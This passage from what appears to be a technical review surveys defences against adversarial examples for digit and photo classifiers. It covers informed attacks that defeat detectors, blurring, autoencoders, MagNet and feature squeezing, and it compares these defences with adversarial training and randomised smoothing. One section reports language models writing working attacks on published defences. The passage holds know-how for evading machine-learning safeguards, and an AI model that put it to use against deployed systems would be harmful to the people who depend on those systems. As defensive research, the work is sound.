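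A poorly designed attack can make a weak defence look strong, even when the attacker knows the defence. Against dropout uncertainty, Carlini and Wagner first tried an eleventh logit built from the uncertainty score, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. The score depends on softmax probabilities, so once again no single value of $c$ worked. They then fixed several random choices of which units to switch off, which gave several slightly different networks, and added up the attack's loss over all of them. An image that fools all of these networks will probably get a consistent label from new random choices too. This version succeeded 98% of the time.

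The attacker can also evade the principal component detector by restricting the search to changes that leave the last components untouched. A related defence discards the later components before classification. Keeping only the first 25 components made a fully connected network nearly three times as hard to fool, but it was still easier to fool than an undefended convolutional network.

Hiding the details of a defence didn't help much either. For kernel density, Carlini and Wagner gave the defender 95% of the training images and the attacker the other 5%, and the attack succeeded with the same distortion. For the eleventh-class scheme, the attacker trained a copy of the defended network on different data and attacked the copy. The resulting images fooled the real network 98% of the time, with an average distortion of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same procedure without the defence.

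Dropout was the only scheme they did not consider completely broken. On CIFAR-10 it raised the distortion needed for an attack about fivefold, to 1.1, but people still couldn't see the change.

### Attacking through a blur

A mean filter works like a convolutional layer, so an attacker can backpropagate through it. Carlini and Wagner therefore treated the filter and the classifier as one network, $F'(x) = F(\mathrm{blur}(x))$, and attacked that.

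An attacker who ignored the blur could defeat it only by raising κ until the image was still misclassified after blurring, which took three times the distortion. Including the blur in the attack made this extra distortion unnecessary.

Blurring would give the linear 3-or-7 classifier some protection even against an attacker who knows about it. Blurring the image has the same effect as replacing each weight with the average of the 3×3 block of weights centred on it. If neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, these averages are about 0.27 times the size of the original weights. FGSM at 0.25 then shifts the score by about 0.54 if the attacker allows for the blur and 0.22 if not, compared with 1.96 without the blur. Real digit networks may get less protection, because they presumably also respond to patterns several pixels wide. These pass through a small filter almost unchanged, so an informed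 attacker can use them. Blurring also weakens the pen strokes, which may leave the digit closer to the class boundary.

Conversion to black and white, the most successful correction against uninformed attackers, is harder to attack because its output jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut-off and is flat everywhere else. Its gradient is therefore zero, and a simple attack through it fails. An attacker can get around this by applying the real conversion to the image but using a smooth approximation to calculate the gradient. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) used this technique against JPEG compression of photographs, another defence with no usable gradient, and reduced accuracy under attack from 74% to about 1%.

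Whether binarisation protects digits from an attacker who knows about it depends on the distance measure. It does protect them under an L-infinity limit of 0.3, because only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross a cut-off of 0.5 and MNIST has few of those. In L2, binarisation can help the attacker, because raising a black pixel to just over 0.5 turns it fully white. Flipping 16 black pixels therefore takes an L2 distortion of only about $0.5\times\sqrt{16} = 2$. The L0 Carlini-Wagner attack changed an average of 16 pixels to produce a random wrong digit on an undefended network. If a similar number is enough after binarisation, the attacker needs about as much L2 distortion as with no defence.

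### An autoencoder that made attacks easier

Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder corrected far more attacked digits than blurring did, but it did badly when they attacked it and the classifier as one network. The table gives the average distortion in their units. The last column is for a different defence, a training method that penalises each layer for changing its output sharply when its input changes.

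| Network | Classifier alone | With autoencoder | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 |
| Autoencoder-based | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 |

If these figures are root mean squares, as seems likely, the defence that looked best against uninformed attackers lowered the L2 distortion needed to fool the convolutional network from about 2.7 to 1.1 when the attacker knew about it.

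A mean filter can't have this effect by itself. Its weights are positive and add up to one, so it never enlarges an alteration in L2 or L-infinity. An autoencoder, which has learned to redraw images, can turn a small change in its input into a much larger change in its output. Gu and Rigazio suggested that theirs had extra blind spots because they trained it without reference to the classifier's task. They concluded that designers should train the whole system together, which led them to the penalty. The penalty raised the distortion by 8% to 27%, and the convolutional network's error on ordinary digits rose from 0.9% to 1.2%.

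### Miller and colleagues' attack on their own detector

Most designers of detectors have not tested them against informed attackers. Miller and colleagues did, though only on CIFAR-10. Their attacker minimises the size of the alteration plus $c$ times the sum of two penalties. One penalty applies while the classifier is still right, and the other while the detector still flags the image. They set the detector's threshold to give a false alarm rate of 14%.

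The attack goes through the photograph one colour value at a time, changing each value by 0.05 and keeping the change if the total loss falls. It stops when two full passes bring almost no improvement. At best, about 25% of attempts fooled both the classifier and the detector, at an L2 distortion of about 2.9. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which doesn't take the detector into account, had escaped detection 19% of the time at a 12% false alarm rate, so knowing about the detector seemed to help the attacker only a little. Miller and colleagues concluded that it is "not so easy" to defeat the classifier and detector together.

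The search was probably too weak to support this. A photograph of this size has 3,072 colour values. On their own CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 distortion of only 0.17, or about 0.003 per value. The pixel-by-pixel search uses steps of 0.05, which are 16 times as large, so it can't make changes that small. It can also get stuck where no single change lowers the loss but a combination would, which is likely with a detector that scores units in pairs. A gradient, by contrast, gives the slopes for all 3,072 values at once.

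The results support the same conclusion. At a distortion of 2.5, fewer than 40% of attempts fooled the classifier, whether or not they also fooled the detector. Although the networks differ and the detector's penalty works against the classifier's, this is about 15 times the distortion that Carlini and Wagner needed. The 25% is therefore best treated as a minimum for what an informed attacker could achieve.

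### Deep neural rejection and FADER

Two later detectors were tested on MNIST against attackers who knew the defence. *Deep neural rejection against adversarial examples* (Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues, 2020) attached a classifier to each of three layers of a digit network. Each classifier scores an image by its similarity to stored training examples, and the scores fall towards zero as the image moves away from them. A fourth classifier combines the results and rejects the image if no digit's score exceeds a threshold. The method resembles OpenMax but uses several layers.

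An attack that ignores the threshold tends to end up in the space between the digits, where every score is low and the system rejects the image. The informed attack avoids this by minimising

$$s_y(x') - \max_{j \ne y} s_j(x')$$

within a fixed L2 distance of the original, where $s_y$ is the correct digit's score and $j$ runs over the other digits but not the "reject" option. It keeps raising a wrong digit's score after that digit has overtaken the correct one, so with enough distortion the score can pass the threshold as well.

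On digits, the three-layer system did slightly better than an earlier version that used only the last layer, and both did better than an undefended network. Both systems eventually failed as the distortion grew. The scoring rule favoured them because it counted any rejection of an attacked digit as a success, and they rejected 10% of even ordinary digits. At that rate, a bank using either system would have at least one digit rejected in nearly half of ordinary six-digit account numbers, if the rejections are independent.

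Crecchi, Melis and colleagues (2020), in *FADER*, made these detectors faster. They replaced the 736 stored examples that the single-layer version compared with each digit with 10 examples that the system adjusts during training. The three-layer version needed at least 20 times fewer examples than before. Resistance to informed attackers on MNIST stayed about the same at L2 distortions of up to 5. The reported accuracies of 96% to 99% on ordinary digits must leave out the rejected ones, because a 10% rejection rate would otherwise cap accuracy at 90%.

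Crecchi and colleagues also noticed that attacks on the three-layer detector often got stuck in the rejection region, where the scores are nearly flat, so the gradient almost vanishes. They computed gradients on a smoother copy of the detector so that the attacks could leave this region.

*Indicators of Attack Failure*, a later paper that Sotgiu co-wrote, looked for signs that an attack had failed because it was flawed rather than because the defence was good. The three-layer detector kept 75% accuracy against the original 50-step attack. A repaired attack, with more steps and a loss that steers the attack away from rejection, reduced this to 3%. The limit on pixel changes was 0.031, the paper's setting for CIFAR-10, so the result probably doesn't apply directly to digits. But it makes the original detector's MNIST results less convincing, because they came from the same kind of attack.

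One simple check of a defence's test results is to run an attack with no limit on distortion. Such an attack can replace a 3 with a real 8, so if it fails, the attack is faulty. CCAT, the defence that rejected many barely altered digits, kept 90% accuracy on photographs in the same tests. But unlimited attacks on it failed for all ten images tried, so the 90% figure is unreliable.

### Attacks written by AI systems

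AI systems have begun to take over the expert work that informed attacks require, so a defence may not be safe just because few people care about it. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) directed the language model GPT-4 as it wrote all the code for an attack on a published MNIST defence.

The AI-Guardian defence covers certain pixels with a secret pattern before classifying an image. Its network is trained to give shuffled labels when the pattern is present, and the system then reverses the shuffle. The attacker has the network but not the pattern, its position or the shuffle, and can send images to the defended system. To find the covered pixels, Carlini submitted a black image and then 784 images with one white pixel each. If the output was the same as for the black image, the pattern covered that pixel. Two further steps recovered the shuffle and the pattern.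 The designers had claimed 98% robustness, but with pixel changes of up to 0.25, the attack produced the chosen wrong digit 92% of the time and reduced accuracy to zero.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) then tested whether AI agents could break defences without human direction. It used 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a course. An attack counted as successful if it cut the classifier's accuracy by more than half. The best agent on the published code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 simplified ones. The agents most often failed at basic engineering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got only 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow.

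Attacks cost about $0.50 to $4 per defence. Coding agents have improved greatly since early 2025, so current models could probably achieve much higher success rates than these. Designers can no longer assume that nobody will bother to attack an obscure defence.

### Adversarial training and randomised smoothing

The failure of blurring doesn't mean that recovering the label is hopeless. Adversarial training recovers it without processing the image, by training the network on attacked digits with their correct labels. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, write the objective as

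$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack. For each training image, PGD searches for the alteration $\delta$ within the limit that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on those altered images. PGD computes new attacks as the network changes, so every training step uses attacks from an attacker who knows the current weights.

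Tramèr calls adversarial training the only empirical defence that has held up over time. In 2022 he measured 94% accuracy on MNIST for one adversarially trained network under pixel changes of up to 0.25, and 72% for another under L2 attacks of up to 2.1. The first figure comes from an attack that uses no gradients, so a combination of attacks might lower it. Even so, these networks classify most digits correctly at distortions that fool an undefended network almost every time, so any blur filter or detector for digits should have to beat them.

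Adversarial training may also help systems that reject images when the network is uncertain. An attacker can raise the uncertainty to cause needless rejections or lower it to get a bad image accepted. Ledda and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks limited both kinds of manipulation on photographs, even though the networks had no defence designed specifically against them.

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee instead of a test result. In the form that Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2019, the system makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. If the classifier gives that label to a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, no alteration with an L2 size below

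$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. The system has to estimate $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

With σ at 0.5 and $p$ at 0.99, the guaranteed distance is 1.16. Covering 2.05, the average distortion of attacks on Carlini and Wagner's undefended network, would require a $p$ of about 0.99998. Doubling the noise to σ = 1 lowers the required $p$ to 0.98, but Szegedy and colleagues' classifier got only 51% of digits right at that noise level. Training on noisy digits would improve that accuracy.

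Gu and Rigazio's experiment, which averaged 20 noisy runs, was a rough forerunner of this method. Carlini notes that certified defences and adversarial training both usually reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

### Why detection is only slightly easier

Many designers turned to detection because they expected it to be easier than recovering the correct label. Tramèr proved a limit on how much easier it can be.

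If an attacker may change every pixel by 0.5, they can turn a black-and-white 3 and a black-and-white 8 into the same uniform grey image. No classifier can recover both labels from that image, but a detector can reject it. In general, correction must fail once an attacker can reach the halfway point between two digits, while a detector could in principle work at nearly twice that distance.

The proof shows that detection has no advantage over correction beyond this factor of two. Its first half uses the corrector described earlier, which searches around a rejected image for one that the detector accepts. If the detector works at distances up to 4, the corrector works up to 2, because the alteration and the search each cover at most 2 and so together stay within the detector's range.

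The reverse construction starts with a classifier that labels a digit correctly at distances up to 2 and turns it into a detector that works up to 4. The detector searches within 2 of the incoming image for any image that the classifier labels differently, and rejects the input if it finds one. Suppose it accepted as an 8 an altered image at most 4 away from an original 3. The classifier would then label every image within 2 of the altered one as an 8, including the midpoint between it and the original. But the midpoint is also within 2 of the original, where the classifier labels every image as a 3, so this can't happen.

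A detector built from a robust classifier rejects an ordinary digit whenever the classifier isn't robust around it. A detector for distances up to 4.2, built from the network with 72% accuracy at a distance of 2.1, could fail to label up to 28% of ordinary digits.

The table compares the results claimed for some detectors with those of the best classifiers Tramèr knew of, tested at half the distance. It includes MNIST detectors by Ma and colleagues (2018) and Raghuram and colleagues (2021).

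| Detector | Dataset | Distance | Claimed accuracy with rejection | Classifier's accuracy at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleventh class | MNIST | L-infinity 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | MNIST | L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | MNIST | L2 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |

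The third claim can't be right. An L2 distance of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class, so the attacker could substitute a different digit.

The 75% for Miller and colleagues appears to be 100% minus their attack's 25% success rate. Tramèr's definition also counts false alarms and ordinary misclassifications as failures. Subtracting their rates for these, 14% and 10.5%, leaves about 50%, which is still far above 30%. Either their detector could be turned into a much better classifier than anyone had built, or a stronger attack would defeat it more often. The second is more likely, given the weaknesses of their attack's pixel-by-pixel search.

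The proof doesn't rule out a good detector that no fast classifier could match, because the corrector's search would take far too long on a real network. Tramèr doubts that this explains the claims made for detectors, because the robustness of current classifiers seems to depend more on the amount of training data than on computing power. Defences with mathematical guarantees support the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier he cites reached 39% at a pixel change of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

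The proof applies only to attackers who can find the worst alteration within the limit. Against uninformed attackers, detection can be much easier than correction, as Xu and colleagues showed with their filters. A detector that catches 98% of such attacks may be useful where attackers are uninformed, but that rate isn't evidence that detection is an easier problem than robust classification.

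## Systems that reject some images and correct others

A system that rejects an image can still process it and try to classify it again. Bendale and Boult did this with the altered hammerhead photograph described earlier. OpenMax rejected the photograph at first, but accepted it as a hammerhead with a probability of 0.79 after a Gaussian blur.

This was a single photograph, and Bendale and Boult gave no success rate. But OpenMax checked the photograph before and after blurring, so it could have rejected the blurred version too. A system that blurs an image and accepts any resulting label can't do this. Combining rejection with blurring is worthwhile if it recovers digits that rejection alone would lose, without letting through many more wrong labels.

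### Which images to correct

A combined system can correct the images its detector flags, or it can reject those and correct the rest. Correcting only the flagged images leaves most ordinary digits unblurred, but any attacked image the detector misses keeps its wrong label. Correcting the unflagged images may fix the labels of attacked images the detector missed, but it blurs every ordinary digit the system accepts.

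Suppose 1,000 attacked and 1,000 ordinary digits arrive. The detector flags 94% of the attacked digits and 3% of the ordinary ones, the same rates as Miller and colleagues' detector against FGSM. Before blurring, the classifier misreads every attacked digit and 0.9% of ordinary ones. After blurring, it misreads 43.8% of attacked digits and 4.0% of ordinary ones. These error rates are those of Gu and Rigazio's convolutional network with the 11-pixel window. Assume blurring works equally well on flagged and unflagged digits. The last row adds a second check with two invented rates. It accepts 90% of the flagged digits that blurring has corrected and rejects 75% of those still misread.

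| System | Attacked: correct | Attacked: rejected | Attacked: wrong | Ordinary: correct | Ordinary: rejected | Ordinary: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject flagged digits, no blur | 0 | 940 | 60 | 961 | 30 | 9 |
| Blur everything, reject nothing | 562 | 0 | 438 | 960 | 0 | 40 |
| Blur flagged digits, accept the result | 528 | 0 | 472 | 990 | 0 | 10 |
| Reject flagged digits, blur the rest | 34 | 940 | 26 | 931 | 30 | 39 |
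| Blur flagged digits, then check again | 475 | 362 | 163 | 987 | 4 | 9 |

Blurring only the flagged digits, instead of every digit, reduces the errors on ordinary digits from 40 to 10 but leaves 34 more attacked digits wrong. Compared with rejection alone, it recovers 528 attacked digits but accepts 412 more wrong labels. The second check keeps most of the recoveries and cuts the extra wrong labels to 103. Rejecting flagged digits first and blurring the rest produces the fewest wrong labels on attacked digits, but it also damages ordinary ones, so it reduces total errors only if nearly half of all digits are attacked.

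The comparison changes with a better corrector, such as Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder, which was trained on examples of the attack. With it, the same network misread 2.6% of attacked digits and 1.1% of ordinary ones. Of every 1,000 attacked digits, correcting only the flagged ones would leave 84 wrong, 60 of them because the detector missed them, while correcting every digit would leave 26 wrong. Correcting every digit would also add only about two errors per 1,000 ordinary digits.

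### An autoencoder that corrects flagged digits

Vacanti and Van Looveren (2020), in *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions*, built a system that corrects only what it flags. They argued that an autoencoder trained to copy pixels may copy the attacker's alteration too. Theirs learns to produce an image that gets the same probabilities from the classifier, whether or not it looks like the original. If $M(x)$ is the classifier's list of probabilities, training minimises

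$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\Vert\,M(\mathrm{AE}(x))\big)$$

over ordinary digits, with the classifier's weights fixed. The same divergence then serves as the suspicion score. If it is above a threshold, the system returns the label of the rebuilt image, and otherwise it returns the label of the original. It never refuses to answer.

The table gives the percentage of MNIST test digits read correctly when the attacker ignored the defence:

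| Attack | No defence | Trained to copy pixels | Trained to match probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0.58 | 98.87 | 99.28 |
| FGSM at 0.1 | 91.09 | 99.01 | 99.28 |
| FGSM at 0.2 | 50.09 | 98.21 | 98.95 |
| FGSM at 0.3 | 17.11 | 96.10 | 98.19 |

Even in the last row, only 1.8% of the digits got a wrong label. The pixel-copying autoencoder did nearly as well as the new one, so most of the improvement came from using any autoencoder. Running every ordinary test digit through the new autoencoder raised accuracy from 99.28% to 99.44%, so limiting correction to flagged digits wasn't needed here to protect accuracy on ordinary digits.

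Vacanti and Van Looveren also report that their score still detects attacks by someone with full access to the classifier and the defence. But they describe this attacker as trying to make the classifier mislabel the rebuilt image. If the classifier still labels the unprocessed image correctly, its probabilities for the two images differ and the score is high. A stronger attacker would also try to keep the score low.

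### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) first rejects images that differ too much from ordinary digits, then corrects the rest. An autoencoder trained on ordinary digits reproduces them well and other images badly, so its reconstruction error, $\lVert x - \mathrm{ae}(x)\rVert$, estimates how far an image is from ordinary digits. On MNIST, the system has two detectors that use this error, each with a threshold that flags at most 0.1% of ordinary validation digits. The system rejects an image if either detector flags it. Otherwise, an autoencoder called the reformer reconstructs the image, and the classifier labels the reconstruction.

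The two parts should cover each other's weaknesses, because the reformer can easily remove faint alterations that the detectors may miss, and the detectors can easily catch heavy alterations that the reformer may fail to remove. If so, the digits that the detectors miss are easier to correct than average, and this order would work better than the worked example suggests.

MagNet scored above 99% on nine of ten attacks, and 92.0% on the L0 Carlini-Wagner attack, when the attackers didn't know about the defence. It reduced accuracy on ordinary digits from 99.4% to 99.1%. The scores for attacked digits count both rejections and correct labels as successes, so they show the share accepted and mislabelled (0.5% for the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack and 8% for the L0 version) but not the share corrected. The FGSM tests used strengths of only 0.005 and 0.010, or at most three grey levels, and the undefended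 classifier still labelled over 91% of those digits correctly, so MagNet's perfect score on them is weak evidence of how well it would handle FGSM at 0.25.

Meng and Chen knew that an attack of medium strength might get past both the detectors and the reformer. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, found this weakness on MNIST at values of κ between 10 and 20, where the reformer was starting to fail and the detectors were not yet effective. Their attack adds a penalty to the Carlini-Wagner objective, equal to a constant β times the sum of the absolute pixel changes. At each step, the attack cancels any change smaller than β and shrinks the others by β. With β at 0.1, a change of 0.08 disappears and a change of 0.5 becomes 0.4, so the changes end up concentrated on the pixels that matter most.

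With κ at 15, about 90% of these digits got past MagNet with a wrong label, compared with 10% for the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack. Their L2 distortion was higher, 2.8 compared with 1.5, but the attacker needed no knowledge of MagNet. Lu and colleagues trained their own copy of MagNet and couldn't reproduce the original results, so the published version may have been stronger. Larger autoencoders and extra detectors helped, but the attack remained effective, and the most elaborate version of MagNet lowered accuracy on ordinary digits to 97.55%.

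MagNet's designers conceded that an attacker who has the reformer's weights can fool it every time. They proposed training several autoencoders and choosing one at random for each image. With eight autoencoders, the system read about 81% of attacked photographs correctly. This is roughly the expected result if the attacker prepares for one autoencoder, nearly always succeeds when the system picks that one (an eighth of the time), and fails on about 92% of images when it picks another.

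An attacker doesn't have to guess which autoencoder the defender will use, however. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders of their own and searched for images that got past all of them. They computed the attack without using the defender's autoencoders, yet it produced the chosen wrong digit 99% of the time on MNIST. The average L2 distortion was 2.25, compared with 1.64 without a defence. They also attacked APE-GAN, which redraws every image and rejects none. APE-GAN raised the distortion only from 2.04 to 2.17, and its "repaired" digits were farther from the originals than the attacked ones were.

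### Feature squeezing

The complete feature squeezing system runs the classifier on three versions of a digit: the original, a black-and-white version, and one smoothed by a 2 by 2 median filter. It measures how much each altered version changes the classifier's probabilities and rejects the digit if the larger change exceeds 0.0029. In tests by Xu and colleagues, it rejected 98.15% of successful attacks on MNIST and 3.98% of ordinary digits. When they raised the threshold so that only 0.4% of ordinary digits were rejected, it caught 78.75% of successful attacks, compared with 95.61% for MagNet's detectors.

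As designed, the system corrects no images, but it already computes a possible correction, the label the classifier gives the black-and-white version. That label was right for 62.7% of all attacked digits, including up to 13% that had never fooled the classifier. Conversion to black and white therefore corrected between 57% and 72% of the digits that had fooled it. If the system returned this label instead of rejecting the image, it would correct most of those digits but mislabel at least 28% of them, compared with fewer than 2% under rejection. A more cautious version could return a label only when the classifier gives both filtered images the same one. Its value would depend on how often both filters lead to the same wrong label.

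He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, first attacked the filters separately and succeeded on every digit they tried:

| Filter | Average L2 distortion needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.38 |
| Black and white | 3.86 |
| Median 2 by 2 | 1.57 |
| Median 3 by 3 | 1.29 |
| Median 5 by 5 | 0.61 |

The largest median filter made attacks easier, presumably because it had already damaged the digits. Conversion to black and white nearly tripled the distortion an attack needed, which is better than the earlier estimate of about 2 for flipping 16 pixels. However, the search relied on random restarts to get around the missing gradient, so it may have missed smaller alterations.

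He and colleagues then added the change in probabilities to the attack's objective and, according to Xu and colleagues, beat an early version of the combined detector, which had a threshold of 0.3076, on every digit. With a threshold of 0.0029 and a different network, Xu and colleagues found that the same attack succeeded on 68% of digits when any wrong label counted, and on 44% when the label had to be the next digit up. Randomly varying the black-and-white cut-off reduced the 68% to 17%, but an attacker who allowed for three possible cut-offs succeeded on 46.5%.

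Xu and colleagues objected that many of the successful images were badly distorted. When they clipped each pixel's change to 0.3, at most 1% of the attacks still worked. This limit favours their defence because black-and-white conversion removes most changes of that size. Clipping a finished attack is also a weaker test than searching for an attack within the limit from the start. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that existing attacks with stronger settings easily evade the combined detector, with little visible distortion.

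### Reed-Muller codes

Fentham, Parker and Ryan (2023), in *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery*, instead built correction and rejection into the labels. They gave each digit a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, and trained one network per position to predict whether the image belongs to a particular set of digits, such as {0, 2, 3, 7, 9}. Any two codewords in a Reed-Muller code differ in at least a set number of positions, so if a few networks are wrong, their combined output is still closest to the right codeword.

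Take a code with eight positions, in which any two codewords differ in at least four. Let the codeword for 3 be 00001111 and the codeword for 8 be 00110011. The system accepts a string that is at most one position away from some digit's codeword and rejects every other string. An attacker who alters a 3 and fools the networks one by one would get these results:

| Networks fooled | Answers | Differences from 3 | Differences from 8 | Output |
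|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00001111 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 00101111 | 1 | 3 | 3 (corrected) |
| 2 | 00100111 | 2 | 2 | Rejected |
| 3 | 00110111 | 3 | 1 | 8 (wrong) |

To make the system classify this 3 as an 8, the attacker has to fool at least three of the four networks that distinguish the two digits. Fooling other networks as well would move the string away from the codeword for 8.

The MNIST system has 16 networks and codewords that differ in at least eight positions, so it can correct up to three wrong answers. The operator may allow fewer corrections. The table gives percentages for PGD attacks computed through the defended system:

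| Largest pixel change | Corrections allowed | Correct | Rejected | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 96.7 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| None | 3 | 99.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 79.0 | 20.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 95.7 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 41.4 | 56.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 89.1 | 3.6 | 7.3 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.0 | 58.9 | 41.1 |
| 0.30 | 3 | 2.1 | 9.0 | 88.9 |

At an attack limit of 0.10, allowing three corrections recovers about nine digits for every extra wrong label. That is worthwhile if a refusal is more than about a tenth as bad as an error. At a limit of 0.30, the system recovers 2 digits in 100 and accepts 48 more wrong labels. The operator has to choose how many corrections to allow without knowing how strong the attacks will be.

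Corrections also weaken the system's ability to reject images that aren't digits. It accepted 0.12% of random noise images as digits with no corrections and 33% with three. If the networks' outputs for noise were random, only about 11% would be close enough to a codeword to be accepted.

At a limit of 0.10, the code with three corrections classified more digits correctly and fewer incorrectly than a unanimous vote of 16 standard networks, which got 50.6% right and 9.6% wrong. At the same limit, CCAT with its confidence threshold rejected every attacked digit and so recovered none.

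But the attack was probably too weak. Matching answers to codewords has no usable gradient, so Fentham and colleagues replaced that step with a small neural network while computing the attack. At an L2 limit of 3, with three corrections allowed, this attack caused wrong labels for 38.2% of digits. Attacks prepared on a different network did so for 47.1%. An informed attacker could use those, so the true error rate is at least 47.1%.

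### The Open-Set Defense Network

The systems above mostly treat rejection as a way to stop attacks. Shao, Perera and colleagues (2020), in *Open-set Adversarial Defense*, wanted a network to label attacked images of known classes correctly and reject images of unknown classes, even if those were attacked too. Their Open-Set Defense Network uses an encoder to turn the image into a set of features. Denoising layers inside the encoder replace each feature with a weighted average of features from elsewhere in the image, giving more weight to similar ones. A classifier whose last step is OpenMax then labels the result.

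During adversarial training, the network also learns to reconstruct the original image from the features of the attacked one, and to predict whether the image was rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Both tasks force the encoder to keep more information than it needs to separate the known classes, which should help OpenMax recognise unfamiliar images.

Shao and colleagues didn't use MNIST, and their closest test used photographs of house numbers. They trained the network on six digits (the known ones) and left out the other four (the unknown ones). The network labelled 89.3% of the known digits correctly under FGSM and 77.9% under PGD. The AUC for separating known from unknown digits was about 0.71 under both attacks. An undefended network with OpenMax had an AUC of 0.913 on unaltered images and 0.564 under FGSM. Shao and colleagues scored labelling and rejection separately, so their results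 don't give the share of attacked digits that the whole system would accept and mislabel.

The attacker in these tests had the network's weights but took only five PGD steps. For unknown digits, the attack only pushed the image away from the known digit the network had predicted. It didn't try to make OpenMax accept the image as a known digit, whereas an attacker using LOTS would.
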